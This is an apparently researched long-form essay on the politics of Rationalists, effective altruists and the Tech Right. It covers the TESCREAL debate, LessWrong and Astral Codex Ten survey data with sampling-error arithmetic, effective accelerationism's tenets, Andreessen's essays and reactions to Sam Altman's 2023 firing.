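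In his "Techno-Optimist Manifesto" of October 2023, Andreessen argues, in White's summary, that the "techno-capital machine" will carry humanity along an upward spiral as long as nobody restrains it in the name of ethics, safety or sustainability. Many Rationalists, by contrast, see the race between AI companies as another case of the fish farms. Every company might prefer to go slowly, but none wants to be the only one that does. So people who want fewer rules for housing or new medicines can consistently want governments to restrain AI. In Truthdig's *‘Effective Accelerationism’ and the Pursuit of Cosmic Utopia*, Émile Torres treats the role of government as one of the main differences between the two camps. Accelerationists think regulating AI would at best be pointless.

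The Tech Right's belief in free markets also had exceptions. Hanania mentions its campaign for the government to rescue depositors at Silicon Valley Bank, which he thinks might be partly explained by self-interest. In American Affairs, a writer who identifies with the technology industry doubts that it was ever as libertarian as people imagined. White suspects that both effective altruism and effective accelerationism are mainly excuses for getting rich, though she concedes that some effective altruists give away much of their income and live modestly.

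### Birth rates

Pronatalism, the belief that people should have more children, connected the groups later and more loosely. Hanania thinks falling birth rates are the best evidence anyone could use against progress. He says the Tech Right worries about them more than most people do and hopes technology will help. He notes that IVF already accounts for a tenth of births in Denmark.

The closest parallel on the other side comes from William MacAskill, a philosopher who co-founded effective altruism. In his 2022 book *What We Owe the Future*, he worries that a shrinking population could leave the world with too few researchers to keep technology advancing. Hanania looks to technology to raise the birth rate, but one remedy MacAskill considers is AI that can do the research instead, which would make more births less necessary.

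People who expect superhuman AI soon have little reason to treat birth rates as urgent. A child born in 2025 will not finish university until the late 2040s, and Yudkowsky thinks AI may have killed everyone by then. Some Rationalists also disliked where discussion of pronatalism was leading. One complained that it was reopening arguments about abortion and gay rights.

### One ideology?

Gebru and Torres think that all this reflects a common ideology. Gebru is a computer scientist who runs an AI research institute, DAIR. Torres is a philosopher who once belonged to the movements they now criticise, and who calls themself an "ardent apostate". The letters of TESCREAL stand for:

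- transhumanism
- extropianism, an early organised form of transhumanism
- singularitarianism, the belief that runaway technological progress is coming and will be good
- cosmism, which looks forward to humans merging with machines and spreading through space
- Rationalism
- effective altruism
- longtermism, the view that improving the far future is a key moral priority

Torres argues in Truthdig's *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares* that these movements should be treated as one. They grew out of one another, beginning in the late 1980s, and repeatedly involved the same people. Yudkowsky, for instance, was an Extropian before he founded LessWrong. Torres also thinks they share a vision of the future in which technology abolishes scarcity and death and fills the universe with trillions of people. In this view, superhuman AI is the quickest way to reach that future, so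 doomers and accelerationists are arguing about whether building it is safe.

Eugenics is the most serious part of the charge. DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle*, which introduces Gebru and Torres's 2024 paper, traces the ideals behind the AI race to the Anglo-American eugenics movement and argues that the movement's racism and contempt for disabled people persist. According to a summary by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, the paper divides eugenics into two waves. The first tried to control who had children. The second began in the 1990s, when genetic engineering seemed to offer a way to improve people within a single generation, and its supporters deny any connection to the first wave's prejudices.

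Torres offers some evidence of continuity. Julian Huxley, who popularised the word "transhumanism" in 1957, later became president of the British Eugenics Society. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, an influential writer on AI risk, once listed the possibility that less intelligent people would have more children as a threat to humanity's future. He had also sent a racist email to the Extropian mailing list. Torres says he later apologised for using a slur but did not withdraw his claim about race and intelligence. Torres also repeats a former effective altruist's report that the movement's leaders tested a scoring system that deducted points from members with an IQ below 120.

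Effective accelerationism appeared too late to get a letter in the acronym TESCREAL, but Torres includes it in the group anyway. On a map of ideologies five feet across, Torres would put it about an inch from effective altruism, and three feet from both would be AI ethics, the field that studies the harm AI does now. Accelerationists want civilisation to use as much energy as possible and longtermists want it to contain as much well-being as possible, but in practice both would settle the galaxy. Verdon has admitted that the two movements "align on quite a few things".

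*The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, Brennan's reply in Asterisk, begins by conceding that Yudkowsky and Andreessen share assumptions most people would find odd. They agree that human minds are not unique, that the future will soon become very strange, and that our descendants should spread across the stars. Brennan compares them to Republicans and Democrats, who both believe in elections, free speech and equality before the law, though they seem to disagree about everything until you try to explain American politics to a medieval peasant.

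They object that Torres confuses the assumptions behind a conversation with the beliefs of everyone taking part in it. Many effective altruists worry about AI without wanting to live forever or colonise space. Brennan also thinks Torres takes thought experiments too literally. Yudkowsky once argued that torturing one person for fifty years would be better than letting an unimaginably large number of people each get a speck of dust in the eye. Torres treats this as a sign of where such reasoning could lead. Brennan considers it ordinary moral philosophy, which is full of repugnant examples that nobody intends to act on.

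Brennan is less convincing in arguing that the thought experiments matter little, since they also say that Rationalists are unusual in acting on some of philosophy's conclusions, and that the danger comes from doing so. Brennan answers that most people stop well before the alarming conclusions, though these people find it hard to explain why they stopped where they did.

Other replies focused on the eugenics argument. The Substack essay *Against TESCREALISM* calls it a genetic fallacy, an attempt to discredit an idea by its origins. The essay adds that two movements can share members without being one movement. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, said he had never met a cosmist. But some people in effective altruism thought their own side was being unfair. One commenter said that all the labels except cosmism fit Yudkowsky and Bostrom, and that many in these communities do support voluntary,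 "liberal" eugenics.

Seth Lazar, a philosopher who works on AI and belongs to neither camp, told Religion News Service that the concept is "highly polemical" and leaves out much of the history of AI. Torres answered that people have good reason to be upset about a movement so powerful and dangerous.

TESCREAL describes the movements' shared origins better than their politics. Torres calls anyone linked to more than one of the seven movements a "TESCREAList", which includes both Musk and Yudkowsky. The label therefore cannot distinguish people who want to outlaw superhuman AI from people who are building it, or Harris supporters from Trump supporters. Hanania wrote in 2023 that TESCREAL, as its critics describe it, was not far from his own worldview. But the Tech Right he described also wanted tough policing and an end to wokeness, which the acronym doesn't cover, and he saw nothing inherently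 right-wing about worrying over human extinction.

Torres calls the fight between doomers and accelerationists a family dispute, and Brennan partly agrees. "The thing Lutherans hate the most is a different kind of Lutheran," they told Religion News Service. The comparison helps explain why David Sacks has repeatedly attacked AI safety advocates, a puzzle Anton Leicht raises in *the devil you know*. Of all the Tech Right's opponents, they are perhaps the most enthusiastic about technology and the least attached to the left. Leicht suggests that old quarrels within Silicon Valley are part of the reason for the attacks. There was little sign of kinship in April 2026, when someone threw a petrol bomb at the gate of Sam Altman's home. AI safety advocates overwhelmingly condemned the attack, and Andreessen blamed the preachers of "an apocalypse cult".

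### How unusual were these beliefs?

Both groups probably differed most from the mainstream left in their views on IQ, especially on IQ and race, though the Rationalists also disagreed among themselves about race. Both also opposed wokeness, but this set them apart less as opposition to it became more popular nationwide.

Few liberals believed in powerful AI, but the belief was common inside AI companies. OpenAI and Google DeepMind both set out to build human-level or superhuman machines, and Altman has credited Yudkowsky with getting many people in the field interested in the idea. By 2026 the belief had spread beyond the industry, and Yudkowsky was discussing AI with Bernie Sanders. Impatience with regulators was even more common. Liberal writers such as Ezra Klein and Noah Smith were making similar complaints about rules that stop people building things. Since most of the industry's donations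 went to Democrats, many people must have believed in powerful AI and wanted fewer limits on building without feeling any need to join the right.

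## Did Rationalists move to the right?

Judging by how they describe themselves, few Rationalists joined the right. In the LessWrong surveys of 2022 to 2024, conservatives and reactionaries together never made up much more than 6 percent of respondents who gave a political label. At the start of 2025, 7.4 percent of Astral Codex Ten readers had a favourable opinion of Trump, who had recently won almost half the national vote. Both figures were higher than a year earlier, so opinions may have shifted slightly to the right. There is less evidence about how Rationalists voted, but most of it suggests they favoured the Democrats.

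### The surveys

LessWrong's census asks people which political label they identify with most. It began in 2009 with 166 responses and grew to 3,083 in 2016, but responses fell to about 300 in 2017 and 61 in 2020. Screwtape, a volunteer who helps run Rationalist meetups, revived the census in 2022.

Alexander's reader survey is much larger. In his summary of the 2025 results on Astral Codex Ten, he tracks only one political measure over time, the share of readers who rate Trump 4 or 5 on a five-point scale.

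| Survey | Responses | Liberal | Libertarian | Social democrat | Conservative | Reactionary | Favourable to Trump |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LessWrong 2022 | 186 | 27.3% | 33.9% | 16.4% | 1.8% | 1.8% | – |
| LessWrong 2023 | 558 | 32.3% | 25.2% | 22.3% | 2.0% | 1.2% | – |
| LessWrong 2024 | 279 | 36.4% | 27.5% | 17.8% | 5.0% | 1.2% | – |
| Astral Codex Ten 2024 | 5,982 | – | – | – | – | – | 4.3% |
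| Astral Codex Ten 2025 | 5,975 | – | – | – | – | – | 7.4% |

The LessWrong percentages leave out people who skipped the politics question. Smaller groups, such as socialists, greens and anarchists, make up the rest.

LessWrong survey respondents were, as a group, further left in 2023 than in 2022. The combined share of liberals and social democrats rose from 44 to 55 percent, while the libertarian share fell from a third to a quarter. A year later, liberals and social democrats still made up 54 percent of respondents, but the conservative share had risen from 2 to 5 percent.

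The combined share of conservatives and reactionaries in the census nearly doubled from 2023 to 2024. This is the census's best evidence of a shift to the right, but it depends on only sixteen people each year. Ten conservatives and six reactionaries answered in 2023, and thirteen conservatives and three reactionaries answered in 2024. Their share rose only because about half as many other people took part in 2024.

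Counting libertarians as part of the right affects the figures more than any change between years. Conservatives and reactionaries alone were 3.6 percent of respondents in 2022, 3.2 percent in 2023 and 6.2 percent in 2024. With libertarians included, the figures are 38, 28 and 34 percent, so this broader "right" was smaller in 2024 than in 2022. A libertarian who wants low taxes, open borders and legal drugs agrees with Republicans on taxes but with hardly any of them on open borders.

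Comparisons with the 2010s are harder because the labels changed. The early surveys offered libertarian, conservative, liberal, socialist or communist. "Social democrat" replaced "socialist" in 2014, and by 2022 people could choose either, as well as several new labels. Someone could have gone from socialist to social democrat to green over a decade without changing their opinions. Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, looked at a few surveys from across the census's history and thought the share of liberals had stayed about the same. Responses are also scarcest for 2017 to 2021, a period that includes most of Trump's first term, the pandemic and the quarrel with The New York Times.

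### Problems with the samples

LessWrong's census respondents choose whether to take part rather than being sampled at random, and the results depend on who hears about the census. In 2023 Screwtape asked people with an audience among Rationalists to advertise it on different days, to see which of them brought in the most responses. About 17 percent of respondents came through Discord, a chat service, and 3 percent through the podcast The Bayesian Conspiracy. The next December he was busy and promoted the census less.

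The mix of respondents therefore changed in 2024. About 52 percent had taken an earlier census, compared with 31 percent in 2023. If long-standing members are more conservative than casual visitors, or just more willing to say so, this change alone could have raised the conservative share.

Alexander's sample has a similar problem, because his invitation and prize appeal most to people who already like the blog. He invites all his readers to spend 20 to 30 minutes on the questions, and Astral Codex Ten's *Take the 2025 ACX Survey* offers free subscriptions to five randomly chosen respondents. Responses also fell by about a quarter between 2020 and 2025, and those who stopped answering may have been further left than those who continued.

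In the 2022 census, Screwtape let people who chose "other" write in their own label, and he suspected that this had split the vote. When he removed the option in 2023, liberals overtook libertarians, and he thought this proved him right. But *2022 Survey Results* lists 56 libertarians, 45 liberals and only 10 people under "other". Even if all ten had called themselves liberals, the libertarians would have stayed ahead by one. Most of the change must have had another cause, probably the small sample and a different set of respondents. The same summary also gives the conservative share as 1.2 percent, but three people out of 165 is 1.8 percent.

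The word "liberal" is also ambiguous. About half of LessWrong's survey respondents live outside the United States, and in much of Europe and in Australia a liberal may well be a supporter of free markets. Among Americans alone, Screwtape found a larger share of social democrats and a smaller share of libertarians than in the whole sample.

The census's most important limitation for Read's thesis about Silicon Valley may be where its respondents live. In 2023, 82.5 percent of respondents to a question about LessWrong's California community had never visited it, and only 27 people had spent years there. A few hundred well-connected Rationalists in Berkeley and San Francisco could have moved a long way to the right with little effect on the census results.

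It would also miss most of what happened in tpot. Only 5.6 percent of respondents in 2023 considered themselves members of tpot or Vibecamp, a festival connected with it, and another 7.3 percent answered "sorta".

Screwtape knows that his census and Alexander's survey may reach different people. In *The General Social Survey and the ACX Survey*, he treats either as a reasonable approximation of the Rationalist community and mostly uses Alexander's because it is larger. A larger sample reduces random error, but it doesn't correct for bias in who responds.

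### Chance and selection

In *jenn's Shortform*, the LessWrong user jenn (2025) raised the possibility that the right-wing share of Rationalists rose by five percentage points over ten years. Surveys might not settle whether it did. If one survey of 1,500 people found that 15 percent were right-wing and a later survey of 500 found 20 percent, the difference could be a real change or could come from who happened to answer.

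Statisticians measure the effect of luck with the standard error, which is roughly how far a random sample typically misses the true figure. For a share p in a sample of n people, it is the square root of p(1 − p)/n. In the first survey this comes to 0.9 percentage points, and in the second to 1.8. The standard error of the difference between them is:

√(0.15 × 0.85 / 1,500 + 0.20 × 0.80 / 500) ≈ 0.020

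This is about 2 points. The observed gap of 5 points is two and a half times as large, and if nothing had really changed, chance would produce a gap that big only about 1% of the time. So chance is not a very good explanation.

But this calculation assumes that everyone was equally likely to answer. In a community of 10,000 people, 1,500 of them right-wing at the time of both surveys, the second survey could get answers from 100 right-wingers and 400 others. The response rates would be about 6.7 percent and 4.7 percent, a difference that would probably go unnoticed. Yet the sample would be 20 percent right-wing, while the community was still 15 percent right-wing. Collecting more answers in the same way would shrink the standard error without correcting this bias. Selection is therefore a bigger worry than chance when people choose whether to take part.

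The share of conservatives and reactionaries among LessWrong survey respondents rose by 3 percentage points between 2023 and 2024, with a standard error of about 1.7 points. Chance alone could easily explain that rise, and the mix of people who took part also changed.

Trump's rise among Alexander's readers was also about 3 points, but it is unlikely to be sampling error, because almost 6,000 people responded each year and the standard error is only 0.4 points. Selection could explain the rise only if Trump's admirers had become nearly 80 percent more likely to take the survey, relative to other readers, than a year earlier. That is possible, since people may be more willing to answer political questions after their side wins, but it seems more likely that some readers warmed to Trump or that people who already liked him started reading Alexander.

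The change was still small in absolute terms. About 260 readers rated Trump favourably in 2024 and about 440 in 2025, while more than nine in ten did not in either year. Alexander jokingly called the new figure "a whopping 7.4%" and attributed the increase to Trump's election victory and political rehabilitation. The measure also does not capture shifts among readers who did not rate Trump favourably, such as from detesting him to mildly disliking him.

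The survey was due to close around 5 January 2025, two weeks before Trump took office, so readers judged him before he imposed his new tariffs or shut down the US Agency for International Development (USAID). Those extra 180 people may have changed their minds by the end of spring.

Later surveys exist, but the published trends appear to end there. The *2025 Unofficial LessWrong Census/Survey* (2025) closed in early January 2026, shortly before the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic became public. Alexander usually surveys his readers around the new year, but Astral Codex Ten's *Sitemap* (2026) lists no survey between January and mid-April, and he sent out his 2026 survey later in the year. People who took it had already seen the government punish Anthropic, so it will be hard to separate any earlier political shift from their reaction to the punishment.

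### Opinions on particular issues

The 2022 census also asked for positions on several issues, which are a more precise guide to people's views than labels. Each used a scale from 1 to 5. The average answer on abortion was 4.2, where 5 meant strongly pro-choice. On immigration it was 4.1, and more than half of those who answered chose 5, the most open policy. Respondents were fairly favourable to a basic income, at 3.7, and slightly favourable to feminism, at 3.4. They leaned slightly towards lower taxes and a lower minimum wage.

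Respondents to the same census rated "human biodiversity", a phrase that people who believe in genetic differences between races often use for their view. The average was 2.9, almost exactly in the middle of the scale. This fits Rationalists' earlier disagreement about race and IQ, and is probably a higher score than most liberal groups would give.

In a 2023 survey, LessWrong respondents rated political statements on a scale where 5 meant strong agreement. The claim that a woke culture had taken over academia and was suppressing dissent scored 3.2, and the claim that differences between men's and women's jobs and incomes prove there is still a great deal of sexism scored 2.8. Opinions on both varied widely, with the middle half of answers running from 2 to 4. Distaste for wokeness was evidently common on LessWrong, but many members did not share it. Respondents were much more united in doubting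 the state's competence, giving a score of 2.0 to the statement that the government knows how to balance costs and benefits.

The answers show what a typical respondent believed shortly before the 2024 election, but not whether those beliefs had changed, because the published results do not include the same questions from other years. Someone who favoured abortion rights and nearly open borders, and had doubts about both regulators and campus activists, would have been uncomfortable in Trump's party.

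The loudest Rationalists may also be unrepresentative of the rest. When Alexander writes about crime, his comment section seems to him full of people demanding ever harsher punishment, so in 2025 he asked his readers what they would do with a shoplifter. For a first offence, 86 percent wanted no jail time. For a tenth, 66 percent wanted a month or less and 1.3 percent chose death.

Alexander found the same contrast on homelessness. Most respondents wanted the police to arrest people in an encampment who harass others but otherwise leave the camp alone, though some of them would also have institutionalised anyone who seemed mentally ill. To reconcile this with the comments, Alexander suggested that the commenters might be arguing about the second-best policy, since courts may be unable to prove which residents are dangerous. Even so, anyone who judged the blog's readers by its comments would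 place them much too far to the right.

### Votes

The census has little data on voting, and some of it is contradictory. *2022 Survey Results* gives the party affiliations of American respondents twice, once as 36 Democrats and 2 Republicans and once as 36 Democrats and 7 Republicans. In both lists, Democrats outnumber Republicans by at least five to one. The page also reports in one place that three quarters of respondents answered yes to a question about voting, and in another that three quarters answered no.

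Shlegeris guessed that the share of Rationalists voting Republican had fallen since the early 2010s because of Trump. LessWrong's Oliver Habryka made a similar guess about the last three elections. He put American Rationalists, from memory, at around 60 percent Democrats, 30 percent libertarians and under 10 percent Republicans. Both men know the community well, but people may be reluctant to tell friends they voted for Trump.

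An anonymous commenter noticed several posts making an effective altruist case for Trump in 2024 but none titled "Rats for Harris" ("rats" is a nickname for Rationalists). Habryka replied that such a post would have been odd when a large majority of Rationalists already voted Democratic. The few who backed Trump had more reason to write essays explaining their choice than those who voted as most of their friends did, so the number of essays is a poor guide to how many Rationalists supported him.

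### Reacting against whatever is dominant

The commenters were replying to a theory that jenn posted in 2025 to explain why the community had become "a bit more right wing". According to the theory, many of the people who found LessWrong in its early years came from online atheist circles. In jenn's view, they shared an unusual irritation at seeing the dominant culture endorse an obviously bad idea, more than a disbelief in God. At the time, the ideas that irritated them came from conservative Christians, who said that homosexuality was sinful or that a designer had created living things.

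By the 2020s, according to jenn, few people encountered that kind of Christian online. They encountered crude versions of social justice claims instead, such as that IQ is a white supremacist invention or that men and women do not differ biologically. So the same type of person now joined the community already annoyed with the left. These claims stood out because editors, academics and other cultural gatekeepers seemed to endorse them, even if other groups held equally bad or worse beliefs.

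The theory made jenn less sad about the change, because it meant the newcomers were still the same sort of people underneath. Under the theory, the shift could also reverse, since people who discover the community in 2030 might be fixated on disproving a different set of fashionable beliefs.

A user called sanyer objected that what people see online depends on recommendation algorithms. Sanyer's own feed had hardly any of the crude left-wing claims but was full of absurd right-wing ones. Jenn did not see the left-wing claims either, and revised the theory to say that the big platforms mostly show people content *attacking* social justice. This version is more plausible, but it would mean that newcomers were reacting against a caricature circulated by the left's opponents, and that the gatekeepers mattered much less.

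If the theory is true, newcomers should be further right than veterans. Anyone with the census data could check this, since it covers both politics and time in the community, and more than half of the 2023 respondents had arrived within the past five years. The published totals are very weak evidence against the theory. Conservatives made up a larger share in 2024, when more of the respondents were veterans, but each year had only sixteen conservatives and reactionaries.

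### A near opponent and a distant one

The anonymous commenter drew a different explanation from Alexander's 2014 essay on near and distant enemies. Most Rationalists live and work among progressives, so the left had become their "outgroup" and the right their "fargroup", too remote to provoke them.

The commenter quoted a writer who felt this way. Bad Republican laws could still hurt the writer, and could hurt poorer people much more, but Republicans "aren't taking over my social circle or screaming in my face". To the writer, the average Trump voter had come to seem like an inhabitant of a distant country. A person in this position may constantly argue with the left while always voting against the right.

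A related explanation is that Rationalists lacked information about the right, which can mislead even people with no strong feelings about either side. Wei Dai admitted that he saw less of the right's behaviour than of the left's, and the anonymous commenter thought that a lack of information had misled the community. Nobody on LessWrong seemed to have worried about the right cancelling people in the way Wei Dai and others worried about the left. Many EA Forum users were then shocked when the new administration shut down USAID, although Project 2025, a conservative plan for Trump's second term, had discussed cracking down on the agency.

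Habryka accepted only part of this. He agreed that Rationalists had become more hostile to the left over about a decade, and that living in left-leaning coastal cities had given them "antibodies against wokeness". But he thought they understood fairly well how anti-intellectual the right could be, and rarely wrote about it because almost none of them were tempted to join the right. He also noted that opposition to wokeness had become more popular everywhere. If Rationalists only moved with the rest of the country, their shift may not need an explanation specific to them.

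The anonymous commenter has the better evidence on forecasting, since people who were surprised by a policy that its supporters had published in advance were probably not paying attention. Habryka is more convincing on allegiance, because ignoring the right is very different from supporting it, and the surveys fit his view that few people moved to the right.

### Tone and associations

Shlegeris doubted that there was much of a shift to explain. He accepted that opposing wokeness had for a while been Rationalists' main political fight, and that this made them look more right-wing. But looking right-wing did not mean that their opinions or votes had changed.

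In response, jenn withdrew the suggestion that the community was becoming right-wing, calling it a strong overstatement, and argued instead that rationalists were still very progressive but had shifted slightly and noticeably to the right. According to jenn, they linked more often to right-wing writers such as Hanania and Cremieux, a pseudonymous blogger on genetics and IQ, and said less about some controversies that mattered to the left. They also trusted the government less and markets more, and enthusiasm for higher birth rates had made some of them willing to reopen old arguments about abortion and gay rights. jenn did not expect many more of them to vote Republican, because doing so is more a sign of belonging to the Red Tribe than of holding particular opinions.

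Much of this list concerns what Rationalists discussed and whom they read, and Shlegeris replied that neither was new. LessWrong users had debated Yarvin and other neoreactionaries in the site's early years, along with the libertarian economist Bryan Caplan, and there had always been some discussion of race and IQ. He thought the typical Rationalist already had strong libertarian sympathies ten years earlier. When jenn suggested that the right-wing share might still have risen from 15 to 20 percent, he answered that a change of that size over a decade was ordinary and hardly needed a cause, and that anyone proposing one would also have to explain why its effect was so small.

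The census results are a serious problem for both main theories. If irritation with the dominant culture drives the community's politics, or if people mainly turn against their neighbours, ten years of intense argument about wokeness should have produced many more conservatives than the census found. Both theories better explain what Rationalists chose to complain about.

The meaning of the labels may also have changed. ChristianKl, another LessWrong user, observed that Rationalists generally dislike deferring to authority, a trait that seemed left-wing around 2010 and more right-wing by 2025. He gave the example of the journalist Glenn Greenwald. In ChristianKl's view, Greenwald had kept the same positions for two decades on the issues he cares about most, while the public went from seeing him as clearly on the left to often placing him on the right.

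A user called Viliam distinguished three cases that an outsider could easily confuse. A person may change their mind, keep an opinion that others have started to call right-wing, or say something they always believed but once feared would get them fired. Viliam's own experience was of the second kind. People around him who insisted that IQ was a myth called him right-wing for disagreeing, while others who insisted that charity was stupid and the poor should be left to die called him left-wing for disagreeing with them.

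Viliam thought the first step should be to find evidence that the community was further right than ten years earlier, when people already called it right-wing because of its debates with neoreactionaries. This seemed reasonable to jenn. The shift matched jenn's experience, but jenn conceded that the reasons for this impression might be "pretty idiosyncratic".

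## How did they quarrel over the speed of AI development?

Read thinks faith in AI did the most to unite Rationalists and the Tech Right, but they also fought about AI more than anything else. The fight began in 2022 with jokes on Twitter. By the end of 2025 it had drawn in a state legislature, a White House adviser and a political fund with more than $100 million.

### The case for acceleration

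Beff Jezos launched effective accelerationism in May 2022 with a tweet that he later admitted was partly a "shitpost", according to The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back*. He and a few other pseudonymous users had been talking on Twitter's audio service at three or four in the morning. He told Andreessen in early 2023 that they "started ripping on EAs and AI safety", according to diyhpl.us' transcript of the conversation, *twitter spaces bayeslord v. pmarca* (2023).

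The founders also had serious motives. Jezos said that clever friends had become depressed about the future after reading too much LessWrong and Yudkowsky, and that he had heard of suicides. His co-founder, who posted as bayeslord, had been alarmed by a 2019 paper by Nick Bostrom on how civilisation might survive very dangerous inventions. Bayeslord paraphrased Bostrom as recommending worldwide surveillance, predictive policing and a world government. Sam Bankman-Fried was then gaining political influence, and bayeslord feared that people with such ideas might soon have the money to carry them out.

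In July 2022, Beff Jezos and bayeslord (2022) set out their argument in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*. It runs roughly as follows:

1. Matter tends to rearrange itself into forms that capture more energy from their surroundings and turn it into entropy, or disorder. The authors take this from the physicist Jeremy England's work on the origin of life.
2. Life spreads because many organisms use up energy faster than a few. Intelligence continues the process by helping organisms find resources.
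3. Companies and states behave like larger organisms that compete for resources. Capitalism is therefore a form of intelligence, which moves resources to whatever is useful to civilisation.
4. Nobody can steer such a system from above. Regulators see too little of it, their models are too simple, and their rules remove the variety it needs in order to adapt.
5. People should therefore help the process along, towards a civilisation that captures energy on ever larger scales. Its minds may eventually run on machines instead of in human bodies.

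The fourth step relies on a theorem by the statistician Ronald Fisher. In the authors' summary, average fitness in a population rises in proportion to the variance in fitness. Suppose half of an economy consists of firms that grow by 10 percent a year and half of firms that grow by 2 percent, so average growth is 6 percent. A year later the fast firms make up more of the economy, and average growth is about 6.15 percent. If a regulator had made every firm grow by exactly 6 percent, the average would have stayed at 6 percent. Jezos accepts that more variety means more potential for harm as well as gain. But the theorem describes a population that survives to keep adapting, and Yudkowsky fears that one experiment could kill everyone.

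### The Rationalists' replies

The most common objection was that the fifth step doesn't follow from the others. Even if the universe favours whatever uses the most energy, that doesn't make using energy good. A commenter on the notes imagined a doctor who refuses to treat a middle-aged woman's cancer and lectures her family on how the nitrogen in her body will nourish younger living things. In the EA Forum discussion *What are some good critiques of e/acc*, another critic complained that accelerationists answered this objection by saying anyone who fights the universe will lose. The critic found this strangely defeatist for a movement that presents itself as brave.

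A contributor to LessWrong's *What's the deal with Effective Accelerationism (e/acc)* suspected that a committed accelerationist would use the Rationalists' own theory against them. Rationalists fear that an AI will develop goals its makers never intended. The accelerationist would reply that this has already happened with humans, because the universe "wanted" entropy and produced creatures who care about love, friendship and survival.

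The physics argument also has a gap. Thermodynamics describes the direction in which a process tends to go but not how fast it goes. The speed matters because a reaction that releases its energy too quickly explodes.

Mowshowitz (2023) reports in *Based Beff Jezos and the Accelerationists* that Yudkowsky doubted he and Jezos had much to debate. Yudkowsky thought they both expected much the same outcome from unrestrained AI, the replacement of humans by machines, but that Jezos approved of it. Mowshowitz agreed, but distinguished Jezos from his followers. Surveys suggested that only about 15 percent of people who used the e/acc label shared Jezos's view, and Mowshowitz thought most of the rest had not thought the matter through.

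Several LessWrong readers thought Yudkowsky and Mowshowitz had misread Jezos. His notes say that conscious intelligences would outcompete "zombie" ones, which lack consciousness. If so, machines that replaced us would at least have experiences. One reader went further and expected advanced AIs to care about other minds. This reader rejected what Rationalists call the orthogonality thesis, the claim that a mind of any intelligence can have almost any goal.

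The orthogonality thesis, which holds that a highly intelligent machine could have any goal, explains the disagreement better than the thermodynamics does. People who accept it have a very strong reason to slow down, while those who think intelligence or market competition tends to produce decent values have little reason to. Neither side had much evidence about machines more capable than humans, and one commenter wanted people to settle the point about zombies by experiment. Jezos and bayeslord had repeatedly said they supported work on aligning AI with human welfare. According to The New Atlantis, bayeslord called it valuable "reliability engineering" but wanted "the apocalyptoids" to lose.

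E/acc was not yet a right-wing cause. In an informal Twitter poll, its supporters split about evenly between left and right. Jezos thought the fight between acceleration and "degrowth" had replaced the old left-right culture war.

### Andreessen's two essays

Andreessen gave the movement a much larger audience. In the conversation with its founders, he called himself an "un-ironic accelerationist", though he wasn't sure he qualified as a full member. He favored acceleration because he thought economic growth had stagnated since the 1970s and that politics turns into a fight over who gets what when there is little growth.

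By mid-2023, AI safety had become a mainstream subject. In March, more than a thousand people, including Musk, signed an open letter asking laboratories to pause, for at least six months, work on models more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4. In May, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed a statement that AI posed a risk of extinction. Andreessen answered on 6 June with "Why AI Will Save the World", an essay of nearly 7,000 words (Guzman, 2023). He later said he wrote it because a "hysterical freakout" had reached Washington (Shin, 2023).

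In the essay, published on the website of his firm, a16z, Andreessen argues that AI is code that people own and control. He says that evolution gave animals the drive to fight for survival, that nothing has given AI such a drive, and that AI will no more come to life than a toaster will. He also asks what evidence could prove the doomers wrong.

Rationalists answered the first point, that AI isn't alive, by noting that a chess program isn't alive either and still beats people who get in the way of its winning. Andreessen's demand for a test is harder to meet, because the outcome they fear most would leave nobody to record the result. But the demand applies to him too, since he never says how to recognize a dangerous AI while it can still be switched off.

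Andreessen then questions his opponents' motives, which he says he would normally avoid. He borrows a theory about the prohibition of alcohol in the 1920s. In SiliconANGLE's (2023) summary, the "Baptists" spread a moral panic and the "Bootleggers" take advantage of it. Andreessen expects the Bootleggers to win, since big companies can turn new rules into protection from competitors. He also thinks some of the Baptists are Bootleggers themselves, "paid to be doomers" by the universities, activist groups and think tanks that employ them.

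He also says that people who build AI while warning about it are advertising how important their work is, and that the other doomers belong to a cult, one of the many California has produced, with the apocalyptic beliefs typical of such groups. He says that some of its members want airstrikes on data centres. This was a hostile summary of a Time article from that March, in which Yudkowsky said that governments should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre to enforce a ban on large training runs.

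Andreessen distinguished AI safety people from people who wanted chatbots to avoid hate speech, and noted that the first group resented the second for taking over its vocabulary. But he opposed both, and devoted a long passage to the "thought police" who, he believed, had censored social media and would now censor AI. A Rationalist who disliked wokeness could agree with that passage, but a few paragraphs away Andreessen described people with the Rationalists' fears about AI as cultists.

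In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, published on 16 October, Andreessen (2023) compares slowing AI to murder. In a section called "The Enemy", he lists "existential risk" first among the names of a sixty-year campaign against technology, ahead of sustainability, social responsibility and tech ethics. He insists that his enemies are bad ideas, not bad people, and invites people captured by those ideas to become allies. The essay ends with a list of "patron saints" that begins with Jezos and bayeslord and includes Nick Land, the British philosopher of accelerationism whom neoreactionaries admire.

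Much of the manifesto praises things few Rationalists would have objected to, such as markets, nuclear power, prosperity and settling other planets. Mowshowitz wrote that nearly everyone he knew who feared extinction from AI was far more enthusiastic about nuclear power, and most other technology, than the general public. Rationalists thought Andreessen was treating progress as a single dial that everyone must want to turn either up or down. A commenter on Slow Boring, a policy newsletter, attributes the name for this error, "the dial of progress fallacy", to Mowshowitz.

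Dwarkesh Patel, a podcaster who had interviewed Andreessen earlier that year, responded to the manifesto with criticism. Andreessen then blocked him on Twitter, according to the encyclopedia article *Techno-Optimist Manifesto*. One of Patel's readers defended Andreessen's refusal to argue, saying that nobody can argue with a cult.

### The firing of Sam Altman

On 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Two of the four directors who voted him out, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, had links to effective altruism. A third was Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave for Microsoft, and Altman was back in charge four days after his removal.

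Accelerationists immediately blamed doomers. Lichtenberg (2023) describes the reaction that weekend in *Billionaire ‘techno-optimist’ Marc Andreessen is tweeting up a storm about Sam Altman*. Andreessen posted "E/acc!" and shared a thread in which a manufacturing entrepreneur told "doomer people" that they had used their one chance on a "ridiculous stunt". Jezos replied that effective altruists had always planned to infiltrate and subvert, and advised founders to choose boards friendly to e/acc. David Sacks wanted Altman reinstated, the directors replaced with founders and investors, and the nonprofit turned into an ordinary company.

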